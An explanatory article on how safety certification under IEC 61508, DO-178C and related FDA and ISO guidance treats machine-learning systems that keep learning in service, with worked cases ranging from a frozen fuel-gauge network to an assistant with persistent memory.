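# Learning in service and why safety-certified systems exclude it

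## What a safety certificate covers and why learning disturbs it

A safety certificate records the judgement of a regulator or an independent assessor that people can use a particular system in a particular setting without unacceptable risk. Aircraft, railway signals and the guards on factory machines all go through some form of certification. The judgement applies to the finished, tested and labelled system that the assessors saw.

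A machine learning system can change after assessors have examined it if its makers leave the learning mechanism on after delivery. The system then keeps updating its own stored parameters using data it meets in operation. Engineers call this learning in service, or online learning, and the main safety standards leave it almost no route to approval. Makers usually use a frozen model instead, whose parameters they fix before approval. Someone who understands the reasons for these rules can tell whether a given product learns in service and judge whether a case for limited adaptation is worth attempting. Where freezing is the only realistic choice, they can also decide what field data to collect and how much testing to repeat before releasing an update.

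### From a hazard to a required level of safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems made of electrical, electronic and programmable parts. Its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator who lifts the cover to clean the blade could lose a hand. A hazard analysis, which is a study of what could hurt someone and how, leads to the requirement that once the cover rises 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Cutting the power and stopping the blade is a safety function, an action the equipment must perform correctly to keep a risk acceptable.

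A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (the IEC's range runs from a bruise to an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover. IEC 61508 grades this dependability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1, the lowest, to 4, the highest. The blade guard in the example gets SIL 2. Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, and higher levels have stricter requirements for design and checking. If one system performs several safety functions, the highest level among them applies to the whole system unless engineers have kept the functions sufficiently independent. A learning component that shares a controller with a SIL 3 function must therefore also meet SIL 3.

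In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures into five classes of severity and states how rare each must be. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the figures for large airplanes. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that each class has a matching development assurance level (DAL), from A to E. DO-178C is the guidance document for airborne software. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, and flight management systems as an example of level C.

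| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
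| No safety effect | no limit | E |

In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), the computer scientist John Rushby explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million flight hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each. If none of these hundred failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than roughly one in a billion per flight hour.

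Nobody can test for that directly. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, and Rushby puts the practical limit for measuring software failure rates at about 10⁻³. Confidence in critical software has to come mostly from evidence about how developers specified, built and checked it. The FAA calls this work development assurance, and the DAL determines how much of it a developer must do. The evidence is indirect, and more of it does not always bring the expected improvement. Rushby cites a study in which static analysis, an automated inspection of program code, found significant numbers of anomalies in level A and level B avionics software, with no discernible difference in rate between the two levels. This is still the main evidence available, and it concerns one particular piece of software.

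### Verification and the baseline

Verification means checking a system against its requirements. For the blade guard, a tester raises the cover 5 mm and checks whether the blade stops within a second. (Whether 5 mm was the right requirement is a matter of validation.) Software tests work the same way, and they depend on the tester knowing the right answer beforehand.

Test results and approval also have to apply to an identified, recorded version of the system, called the baseline. For example, engineers identify the software in an aircraft computer by its part number. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA asks developers to provide a way to verify that number once the software is on the aircraft, protection against corrupted or partial loading, and a mechanism that prevents anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function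 in flight. A developer who modifies previously approved software has to study what the modification can affect, which is called a change impact analysis, and then repeat whatever verification the analysis calls for. A system that changes its own parameters in flight seems hard to reconcile with these precautions.

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes a certificate as resting on claims about which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, evidence from analyses, reviews and tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Rushby writes that assessors have traditionally needed the software, its surrounding system and all the supporting material in their final form. If the software changes afterwards, the argument still relies on evidence about the earlier version.

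### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a function, often an S-shaped curve, to the sum to produce its output. Two trained networks with the same layout differ almost entirely in their weights.

In training, engineers supply examples with known right answers. A procedure called back-propagation takes the difference between the network's output and the right answer, works backwards through the layers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error most steeply. In symbols, with *E* for the error and *η* for the size of the step:

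new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of *E* with respect to that weight)

The engineers repeat this over the examples until the error is acceptably small. Training can also get stuck at a poor set of weights, where every small change increases the error even though a much better set exists. This is one reason to test the result on data not used in training.

A network learns by the same arithmetic in a laboratory and in the air, but who controls the learning and what happens afterwards are different. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by Honeywell and NASA researchers for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) use "training" only for learning that takes place before operation, under controlled conditions and with predefined right answers. They use "learning" more broadly, to include changes a network makes during operation. They treat the distinction as a primary one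 for safety.

Their example of a network that learned only before release is an aircraft fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so no simple formula converts sensor signals into a fuel quantity. The conventional solution is a very large lookup table, which takes up a lot of memory. The developers instead trained a network on data from a detailed computer model of the fuel system and checked it against separate verification data. They also calculated how far its output could stray between the points they had tested, and then froze the weights.

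Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a gauge with a frozen neural network raises much the same concerns in operation as a conventional one, provided someone has thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. They also want the developer to show that the updating mechanism is disabled, so that the gauge cannot start adapting by accident. Even when the network is frozen, its requirements are hard to trace. An engineer can usually point to the lines of ordinary code that implement a requirement, but can seldom do so with a set of weights, and instead has to show that the network behaves as specified. Certification therefore relies more than usual on tests and analysis of the finished network.

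### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the developers had left back-propagation running in flight, using the amount pumped in at each refuelling as the correct answer to learn from. The hazard would still be a crew that believes it has fuel it does not have, and the displayed quantity would still have to be within a stated tolerance of the real one. But part of the design would have changed. The program code and the layout of the neurons would match the drawings, but the weights, which determine how signals are turned into a fuel figure, would be new.

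Once the gauge's weights change, the test results and the mathematical limit on its behavior between test points describe only the old weights. The part number still looks correct but identifies a version that no longer runs, which is arguably worse than an obviously wrong number. The approval also assumes that airplanes are built to the approved design, but after a few months on different routes, two airplanes with identical paperwork would have gauges with different weights.

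The altered gauge might well be better than the original. A conventional design is a compromise across many conditions, and Wilkinson and colleagues say the main strength of adaptation is that it can tune a system to the conditions it meets. But a gauge can also tune itself to noise in its data, and nobody can tell which has happened without new evidence.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that safety assurance in general rests on the premise that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation. Learning in service leaves the specification mostly intact, as it did the tolerance on the fuel gauge. Prediction becomes much harder because the output now depends on the data the network has met, and an engineer can predict it only by knowing that history. Engineers cannot verify the changed version before operation because it does not exist yet.

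Certifying the learning procedure itself would require the verifier to show that the requirements hold for every set of weights the procedure could reach, even though the procedure is ordinary code that stays the same and can have a part number. Weights can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible sets even if the range is narrow. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that review, testing and conventional analysis cannot cover them. Even a single test becomes hard to mark, because the tester doesn't know the system's current state and so can't tell what output to expect.

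The word "conventional" matters in that judgement. Engineers normally verify a flight controller's stability against a mathematical model of the aircraft, but if the controller learns its model in flight, they have no model to verify it against beforehand. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, lists this among the difficulties and adds that advanced control theory could overcome it. So the obstacle is a lack of acceptable evidence, and mathematics might supply some for narrow kinds of adaptation.

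Rushby also objects that an adaptive controller is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. "Fixed" matters more than "deterministic". A learning system can be deterministic, in that the same starting weights and the same data in the same order always produce the same new weights. Wilkinson and colleagues dropped "deterministic" from their analysis, partly because adaptive systems may or may not be deterministic. Removing randomness from a learner does not restore the baseline, though it does make the learner's history repeatable, which helps accident investigators.

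### Delayed binding

Learning is one of several practices that strain the assumption that flight software is made for one application and is complete well before anyone flies with it. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) places adaptive systems at the extreme end of a continuum it calls delayed binding, which covers innovations that postpone the moment when the software's final configuration is settled. Some systems configure themselves when the software loads, and some rearrange themselves after a fault. In integrated modular avionics, suppliers build software separately for shared computers, and the parts are combined only later. Reused and off-the-shelf components also belong on the continuum because they were not written for the aircraft in question.

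Certification was already difficult for systems that don't learn. Rushby noted in 2007 that the configuration data for an airplane's modular avionics could run to 50,000 lines, and that an error in it could disrupt many functions at once. Testing is difficult because many configurations are possible, and any individual system may configure itself only once.

A system that configures itself at loading reaches one definite state, which a program can check before take-off. Rushby proposes this as "just-in-time certification". Part of the checking moves from design to the moment of configuration, and it has to cover only the configuration about to be used. A learning system produces a new configuration every time its weights change, so the check would have to run on board and keep pace with the updates. Rushby accepts that only automated calculations could be moved in this way. He also holds,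 in *Runtime Certification*, that certification is ultimately a human judgement, and a human assessor cannot review each weight update before the next one.

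## Deciding whether a system learns in service

Almost every control system changes something while it runs. An autopilot that overwrites its record of the airspeed many times a second is still the same product, but a fuel gauge that changes its own model weights has become a different one. An assessor has to tell these cases apart before turning to the standards, and the word "adaptive" doesn't help much because engineers use it for both.

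### Where two regulators draw the line

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI is the FAA's term for a frozen model. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so the safety evidence has to cover the learning itself. The FAA avoided the more common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might think they referred to an internet connection. A network connection doesn't show whether a system learns in service, since a frozen model can send data to its maker and a machine with no connection can rewrite its own weights.

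A maker may also record data in service, retrain a learned system and release a new version. The FAA still counts the system as learned, however frequent the updates, as long as each version goes through safety assurance first. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish updates calculated on board an aircraft from updates that a ground station calculates and sends up. But even when a ground station calculates the updates, the aircraft is learning in service if they are sent automatically and nobody assesses them.

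The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The paper's examples are fixed look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, for instance to suit a hospital's patients or a particular physician's preferences. The FDA divides this process into learning, which produces a change, and updating, which puts the changed version into use. It also describes a spectrum from locked to continuously adaptive algorithms. When the agency issued its final guidance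 on change plans approved in advance, MedTech Dive reported that the AI devices on sale were locked.

The FDA's definition has the advantage that a tester can apply it from outside the system, by feeding in the same input twice and comparing the results. The cases below show that this needs some care.

### The FAA study's taxonomy

Wilkinson and colleagues describe an adaptive system by four factors, which give an assessor more to work with than a yes or no.

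An adaptive system collects data, analyses it, decides what to do and acts. It uses this feedback loop to adjust its own parameters, then repeats it to check whether the adjustment helped. A non-adaptive system may run the same loop, but its decision step only selects from responses that engineers prepared in advance.

The second factor, life-cycle context, is whether the system stops adapting before release, as the frozen fuel gauge does, or keeps adapting in operation, either continuously or from time to time.

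The third is the learning method. In supervised learning, the system compares its output with a right answer. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this the easiest kind to verify, and it can take place in service if the system has an onboard model of the desired response. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns without right answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions to find out which bring the best reward, and in service it would be trying them on real passengers or patients.

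The last factor is the role the adaptation plays. A program that searches recorded flight data for signs of wear can learn fairly freely, because an engineer can check its findings before anyone acts on them. If the same program runs in flight and triggers an automatic response, a false alarm becomes a safety matter. The role strongly affects how much it matters that a system learns, but it does not determine whether the system is learning.

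### The questions, in order

An assessor should begin by identifying what changes during use. This can include weights, constants, tables, stored text and the program's structure. As examples of structural change, Wilkinson and colleagues mention networks that add neurons during operation and software that reassigns its own code as it runs. For each item, the assessor needs to know whether the system alters it in response to its own experience, or whether a person or a fixed rule selects it.

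The next question is whether the change persists after a restart. If it doesn't, each restart restores the version the makers tested. The restart is a proxy for how long old data can influence the system. Some plant controllers run for years without stopping, so a value in their temporary memory can last as long as one on a disk.

If the change persists, the assessor asks whether its range is bounded. Something must enforce the bound, such as code that rejects any value outside the limits; expecting the values to stay sensible is not enough. Some classification programs create a new category whenever an input fits none of the old ones, so even the list of possible outputs is not fixed in advance.

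A bound is useful mainly because one can then check whether the makers verified the whole range. Suppose an engine controller can correct its fuel supply by up to 20% in either direction, in steps of 0.1%. A test rig could run all 401 possible values at a good selection of engine speeds. A small network of 1,000 weights has far too many combinations to test this way. Even if each weight were restricted to two values, which is far tighter than any real design, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹.

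Finally, the assessor should establish whether the changed state differs between units and who can restore an earlier one. Reinstalling the software does not restore last month's behaviour, because that behaviour also depended on what the unit had learned by then. Someone must have saved the learned values and have the tools and authority to put them back. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to reproduce a fault that appeared in one unit out of thousands.

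These questions inform two separate judgements. The system learns in service or not depending on what changes and whether the change lasts. If it does learn, the bounds on that learning and their verification determine whether ordinary methods can cope with it. A system that learns harmlessly is still learning, so calling it "not learning" confuses the two judgements.

### Six cases

The table gives answers for the usual design of each system, and a particular product may differ. A gain schedule is a table of control settings. A flight controller needs different settings at different speeds, so engineers work out settings for several design points, and the controller looks up the right ones in flight. A state estimator combines noisy sensor readings into a best estimate of a quantity such as position or speed. An engine's stored fuel correction is a multiplier that the engine controller adjusts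 when exhaust readings show that the mixture is persistently too rich or too lean, perhaps because a part has worn.

| Case | What changes, and why | Lasts after restart? | Bounded? | Whole range verified? | Differs between units? Who can restore it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain schedule | The settings in use; a fixed rule picks them from a table | No | Yes | Yes | No; nothing to restore | Does not learn |
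| State estimator | Working estimates; new readings replace old | Usually no | Usually, by physical limits | Yes, as a fixed method | Only while running; a restart clears it | Does not learn |
| Stored fuel correction | One or a few multipliers; the controller adjusts them from exhaust readings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker tested to the limits | Yes; a technician can reset it | Learns, within narrow limits |
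| Technician's calibration | A few constants; a person sets them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; a technician, from the service record | Does not learn |
| Network that updates its weights | Thousands of weights or more; the network's own errors drive the change | Yes | The weights can be, the behaviour seldom | No | Yes; only someone with a saved copy | Learns |
| Assistant with lasting memory | Stored notes from earlier sessions, which feed into later ones | Yes | In size, hardly in content | No | Yes, and between users; whoever can inspect and erase the memory | Weights frozen, but the system learns |

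### Why the first four are often acceptable

Engineers disagree about whether a gain schedule counts as adaptive control. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, treats it as a partial form. Wilkinson and colleagues call it non-adaptive because the controller only looks up its settings and never refines them. The label matters little. Wilkinson and colleagues left such controllers out of their analysis because the standard methods of DO-178C can check their few predetermined states. Jacklin contrasts them with controllers that use learning algorithms, which had not reached commercial aircraft.

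The state estimator is acceptable for a different reason. Although its estimates change constantly, it calculates them using a fixed rule that engineers can verify in advance against recorded or simulated sensor data. In a well-behaved estimator, old readings lose their influence as new ones arrive. Some estimators also work out a sensor's built-in error and save it for the next start, and these belong in the same category as the fuel correction.

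The fuel correction does learn in service, since the controller itself alters a stored parameter, but it is tolerable because it can do so little. Wilkinson and colleagues do not discuss engine fuel corrections, but they judge that adaptive estimates used for efficiency may raise minimal safety concerns under certain conditions. The designer must establish a safe range, a monitor must detect when a value leaves that range and switch to a conventional value, such as the midpoint, and analysis must show that the sudden jump is safe.

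The jump is easy to overlook. In the example with limits of 20% either way, the midpoint is zero correction, so an engine that had been running on 20% extra fuel would suddenly lose a sixth of its supply, possibly while the driver was overtaking.

The same technique is riskier when the estimate feeds a flight controller. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an error within the permitted range then makes the controller less robust, whereas in the earlier case it only reduced efficiency. Insulin pumps that adapt their dosing to the wearer raise a similar concern. A bound that is good enough for fuel economy may not be good enough for stability or blood sugar control, so acceptance in one product is weak evidence that the technique is acceptable in another.

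When a technician calibrates an instrument, a person makes the change by a written procedure and can record the result, so the instrument is not learning, even though the change lasts and differs from one unit to the next, as a learned change can. DO-178C also provides for this kind of data. Wilkinson and colleagues list, among its objectives, checks that a system's parameter data file is correct and complete. An instrument that recalibrates itself overnight with nobody present is learning, even if it uses the same constants and formula as the technician.

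### What separates the self-updating network

Fuel corrections and network weights both persist, but they differ in what engineers can know about them. Engineers know that a fuel correction of 5% adds 5% more fuel, so they can set a safe range for it. A single weight in a network usually has no such meaning, and its effect depends on all the other weights, so nobody can set a safe range for it in the same way. Limits on the weights are easy to code, but they don't usefully limit behaviour.

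Wilkinson and colleagues warn that in direct adaptive control, where the learning mechanism sets the controller's own parameters, it may also be infeasible to define bounds or a baseline to return to. The case for safety may then rest entirely on mathematical analysis done before deployment.

Many designs are possible between a fuel multiplier and a full network. Rushby's *Certifying for the Unexpected* describes a range from systems that tune control parameters within a fixed model, to suit a particular airplane, to systems that learn with no model at all. The questions about bounds and verification show roughly where a proposal falls in this range, and one near the fixed-model end may be worth pursuing.

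### Mistaking fixed code for a frozen system

A system can learn in service even if its software has not changed since approval, so unchanged software does not prove a supplier's claim that its product is frozen. Back-propagation is fixed code that changes a network's weights, and the program that saves an assistant's memories is fixed code that changes the assistant's stored data.

The assistant is the harder case, because its weights may be fixed as well. A typical design puts a frozen language model next to a store of notes from earlier sessions, and a program adds relevant notes to each new request. Someone who looks only at the weights would class the assistant as learned AI. But it is not locked by the FDA's 2019 definition, because notes saved between January and June can change its answer to the same question. In its later glossary, the FDA describes a locked model as one whose "parameters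 or configuration cannot be updated", and the store of notes is arguably configuration. The safer reading is that the system learns even though the model is frozen.

A system can also learn without any immediate change in its behaviour. The controller that Wilkinson and colleagues analysed updates its parameters in the background but applies them only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a failure. Until then it behaves as a fixed controller, so an assessor could compare its outputs over months of normal flights and find no change.

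For this reason, it is better to examine what a unit stores as well as what it does. An assessor can copy everything stored in a new unit, do so again after some months of use, and ask the supplier to explain each difference. A useful second check is to replay the same recorded inputs through a new unit and a used one, though matching results show only that the two units respond alike to those inputs.

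### Mistaking every changing variable for learning

The opposite mistake is to treat any internal change as learning. By that standard nearly every controller learns, and a rule against learning in service would exclude autopilots as well as networks that update themselves.

Some neural networks contain loops, so their output depends on earlier states as well as the current input, even when their weights are frozen. Such a network would fail a naive version of the FDA's test. So would a state estimator, because the same reading of 90 knots can produce different estimates depending on the readings before it. The test should therefore count the whole sequence of readings since the last restart as the input. The same sequence should then give the same result, however long the unit has been in service.

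Even this test can fail for reasons unrelated to learning. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of programs that run several threads at once, whose output can vary with the order in which the threads reach shared data. The output of a language model that picks its words partly at random varies similarly. Such variation may be a serious problem for certification, but it is a different problem from learning. To distinguish them, an assessor can run the test many times on a new unit and on a used one, and check whether the distribution of results differs between the two units.

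The distinction matters for chatbots. Within a single conversation, earlier messages influence later answers, as earlier readings influence an estimator. If the program discards the conversation at the end, the next user gets the tested version again. A program that saves even a summary for later conversations belongs in the last row of the table.

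## Checking IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it

IEC 61508 has no clause that forbids a system from learning in service. Engineers who look for one usually settle on Table A.2 in Part 3, on software, where the IEC marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended. That entry is narrower and weaker than its reputation, because it covers only fault correction and does not forbid it. The bigger obstacle is the standard's procedure for modifying software, which a system that rewrites its own weights cannot follow.

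The standard has seven parts. Lundteigen's university course text *Functional Safety* (2026) explains that Parts 1 to 4 are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance, while Parts 5 to 7 are guidance that a developer can replace with other suitable methods. Table A.2 and the modification procedure are both in Part 3, so a developer who claims compliance has to address both. Part 7 describes the techniques in the table.

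### The two entries and their grades

Table A.2 lists techniques for designing the architecture of safety software, most of them ways to detect or survive faults. The IEC (1997) graded two of them unfavourably in the final draft of the first edition. The last two rows are there for comparison.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
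| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Graceful degradation (dropping the less important functions first) | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The second edition, from 2010, still lists both techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the same grades for the AI entry in that edition. A developer should quote the grades from whichever edition the project has to meet.

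The IEC defines "not recommended" as meaning that a technique is "positively not recommended" at a given level. It adds that a developer who uses the technique anyway should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique should do the same. AI fault correction is therefore not banned at SIL 3. A team that includes it has to make the same kind of case as a team that omits graceful degradation, which few engineers would call compulsory.

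The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, applies the same grade to people. At SIL 3 it rates one independent person as insufficient to assess the software, but a project can still proceed that way if the team explains why. The grade is therefore a strong presumption against something, though how strong depends on the assessor. The discussion has to take place during planning, which is when the standard calls for agreement. A team that adds a discouraged technique late in the design and hopes to justify it afterwards has missed that stage.

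### What the techniques are

The IEC described both in the 2000 edition of Part 7, which India reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009). AI fault correction is meant to let a system react flexibly to possible hazards by combining several methods and process models with some kind of safety analysis while the system runs. AI programs in separate, differently designed channels would forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. Engineers might take the programs' rules directly from the specification and check them against it. The entry's two references are a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people. The entry does not mention neural networks or learning from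 data.

The description also cites an IEC warning that error-correcting codes properly repair only a predetermined fraction of errors, so a safety system should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it. The IEC seems to have been at least as worried about correction as about AI.

Dynamic reconfiguration aims to keep a system working despite an internal fault. The system detects that a physical resource has failed and moves that resource's functions to those that remain. For example, if a plant controller with three processors loses the one running the emergency shutdown task, it could reassign the task to another. The IEC notes that engineers traditionally used the technique for failed hardware, and that it can also work for failed software if there is enough redundancy.

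### Whether the AI entry bars machine learning

The text of IEC 61508 gives little support to the common reading that its AI entry covers AI in general, including machine learning. Analog Devices reads it this way and concludes that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1. But the entry, in Table A.2, concerns AI used for fault correction. A network that estimates from camera images how close a person is to a robot performs the safety function itself, and the table has no entry for that use. A missing entry doesn't imply a prohibition either. Under the tables of modelling techniques and programming languages, the IEC says not to assume that an unlisted item is excluded.

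In the same post, Analog Devices argues that functional safety depends on simplicity and that deep learning is very complex. This is a better argument, and it doesn't rely on the table. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, finds that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that the conventional standards recommend. Developers therefore have to make other safety arguments to cover the difference. A frozen network is hard to certify under IEC 61508 for these reasons, and the AI entry is a poor explanation of the difficulty.

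The entry on dynamic reconfiguration is the more relevant one for learning in service. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a later ISO and IEC report on AI, goes through the tables of Part 3 and interprets each technique for AI. Under dynamic reconfiguration, it gives the example of a robot whose weights change through its own individual learning, and contrasts this with regular updates that people manage through a process. Such learning is quite different from moving tasks off a broken processor, so a developer could contest this interpretation. But it comes from a joint ISO and IEC group, so a developer who proposes learning in service at SIL 2 or above should expect to have to justify it under this entry. At SIL 1 neither entry is an obstacle, but the modification procedure is an obstacle at every level.

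### The modification procedure

Clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers corrections, enhancements and adaptations to validated software. A note in the IEC draft says that software, unlike hardware, cannot be maintained, only modified. New weights do not restore the approved design, as replacing a worn relay with an identical one does, so they cannot count as maintenance.

To see what the clause requires, suppose a network in a packaging plant estimates the distance between a robot arm and the nearest person, and the arm must stop when that distance falls below one metre. The function is SIL 2. A laser scanner near the floor supplies the correct distances, and the designers let the network keep learning from them during the shift. At 14:03 the network overestimates a worker's distance by 4 cm, and back-propagation slightly changes 6,000 weights.

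| Step | What clause 7.8 requires | What happens at 14:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An authorised request that gives the change, the reason and the hazards it may affect | The program can log the change and the error behind it, but nobody has asked for it |
| Impact analysis | A documented study of whether to repeat the hazard analysis and which life-cycle phases to redo | Nobody does this |
| Return to an earlier phase | The team goes back to the appropriate phase and carries out every later one again | The robot keeps working |
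| Planning | Competent staff, a detailed specification of the change, and a plan for checking it | At best, a general plan from before delivery |
| Re-verification and revalidation | Tests of the changed and affected modules, and of the complete system as far as the SIL requires | An on-board test could do part of this, if the update waited for it |
| Record | The request, the analysis, the decisions, the version history and the test results | A program can record most of what happened |

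Much of this could be automated. A maker could authorise a class of updates in advance, store a set of test images on the robot and have it run them before each new set of weights takes effect. Logging the updates is also easy. But no one is there to perform the impact analysis, which requires judging which hazards the change could affect. Even if an engineer knew about the change, 6,000 small shifts in numbers that have no individual meaning would give them almost nothing to judge from. Impact analysis is highly recommended at all four SILs in the IEC's table of modification techniques, so the problem remains even at a low SIL. Revalidating the complete system, by contrast, has no recommendation at SIL 1 and becomes highly recommended only at SIL 3.

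The second edition makes it clearer that learning in service leaves out the person who should approve each change. Part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) requires change control that prevents unauthorised modifications, and it requires someone to analyse each proposed change and then approve or reject it. Developers also have to establish baselines, be able to rebuild earlier ones, formally document each release, and keep master copies for as long as the software is in use. The robot's weights at 14:02 were a version of the software, but they no longer exist unless someone had arranged to save them.

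Timing is a separate difficulty. The Institution of Engineering and Technology concludes that online learning is inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because the assessment and retesting must be finished before the system goes back into operation. If the network updates its weights once a second and an automated test takes an hour, the network will have updated another 3,600 times before the first result arrives.

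The designers could hold the updates back. The robot would collect its errors for a month, engineers would analyse and test the resulting weights, and the plant would then install them. This would satisfy clause 7.8, whose procedure allows new weights to take effect only after someone has examined them, but it would also turn the product into a frozen model with periodic retraining.

### Parameters that may change

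Many safety devices let the user set a few values, such as the range of a pressure transmitter or an alarm level, and The 61508 Association's guide covers such devices. Changing these values arguably falls outside the procedure, since nobody treats each new alarm level as a software modification. The IEC requires developers to verify that all modifiable parameters are protected against invalid starting values, unreasonable values, unauthorised changes and corruption.

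A developer could try to apply the same rule to a self-adjusting parameter. If the parameter is bounded and the team has validated its whole range, as with an engine's fuel correction, moving from one permitted value to another is arguably part of the approved behaviour. The word "unauthorised" makes this argument harder, because a technician no longer makes the change. The team would have to argue that the approved design authorises the whole range.

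The argument fails for the robot's network, which has too many possible sets of weights to validate. Validation under IEC 61508 must show that the software meets all its safety requirements and performs no unintended functions, both during normal operation and in the undesired conditions that require it to act.

### Railways and road vehicles

Many industries have their own versions of IEC 61508. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that a sector's own standard takes precedence where one exists. It gives the example of EN 50128, which derives from IEC 61508 and supersedes it for railway control software. Medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series is outside the scope of IEC 61508, and airborne software has its own guidance in DO-178C.

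An assessor can't judge a railway project from the grades in Table A.2 alone. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, so the assessor has to establish which of the two the project must meet and check the techniques and change control rules in that standard. An argument that was accepted for a factory robot at SIL 1 may fail for a signalling system at the same level if the railway grades are stricter.

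In a blog post, Analog Devices said it found no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and reasoned that in theory the guidance in IEC 61508 would then apply. It also observed that carmakers already seemed to be using AI widely. The inference about IEC 61508 is doubtful, because a sector standard that omits a technique does not automatically adopt another standard's guidance on it. The post also relied on the first edition of ISO 26262, which was revised in 2018.

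Newer documents fill part of the gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design has limits, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. It also includes material on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is about AI in road vehicles. Neither removes the need to control changes under ISO 26262, so a carmaker that wants its vehicles to learn while driving still has to explain who analyses each change before it takes effect.

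### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is the first document from the two bodies on using AI in functional safety. It is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged.

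The report classifies AI by how it is used, and attaches a rule about learning to each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | Offline, during development only |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions, as in diagnostics | Offline, during development only |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | Offline, during development only |
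| C | Outside the safety function but able to influence it indirectly | Offline, during development only |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | Online learning possible |

Level C covers more products than a designer might expect. For example, a learning controller might run a chemical reactor for maximum yield, while a conventional system shuts the reactor down at high pressure. The controller has no safety function, but if it learns to run the reactor closer to the pressure limit, the shutdown system has to act more often. The report gives a change in this demand rate as its example of level C. To reach level D, the designer has to show that separation and limits on the controller's behaviour prevent any such effect.

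The rule is less firm than the table makes it look. The report presents the table as an example of a classification scheme. A later passage warns that systems that change their own behaviour can drift away from their specification and are difficult to validate. It advises very careful consideration before using them at levels A to C, but does not exclude them. A developer could cite that passage to support a narrow proposal, though an assessor could reasonably reply that the table is more specific.

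TR 5469 repeats the objection that a learning function moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. It also warns that a reinforcement learning system that explores by adjusting process settings at random is dangerous while connected to a hazardous process.

Freezing a model also has a drawback, which the report covers under drift, the gradual mismatch between a frozen model and changing conditions. A change of season or a new sensor with a different bias voltage can degrade a model. Where retraining is not feasible, the report suggests building the model so that it estimates correction factors from its inputs, or so that a person can supervise corrections. Updates also introduce risks, because the system has to determine when it is safe to install one and detect when an installation has failed.

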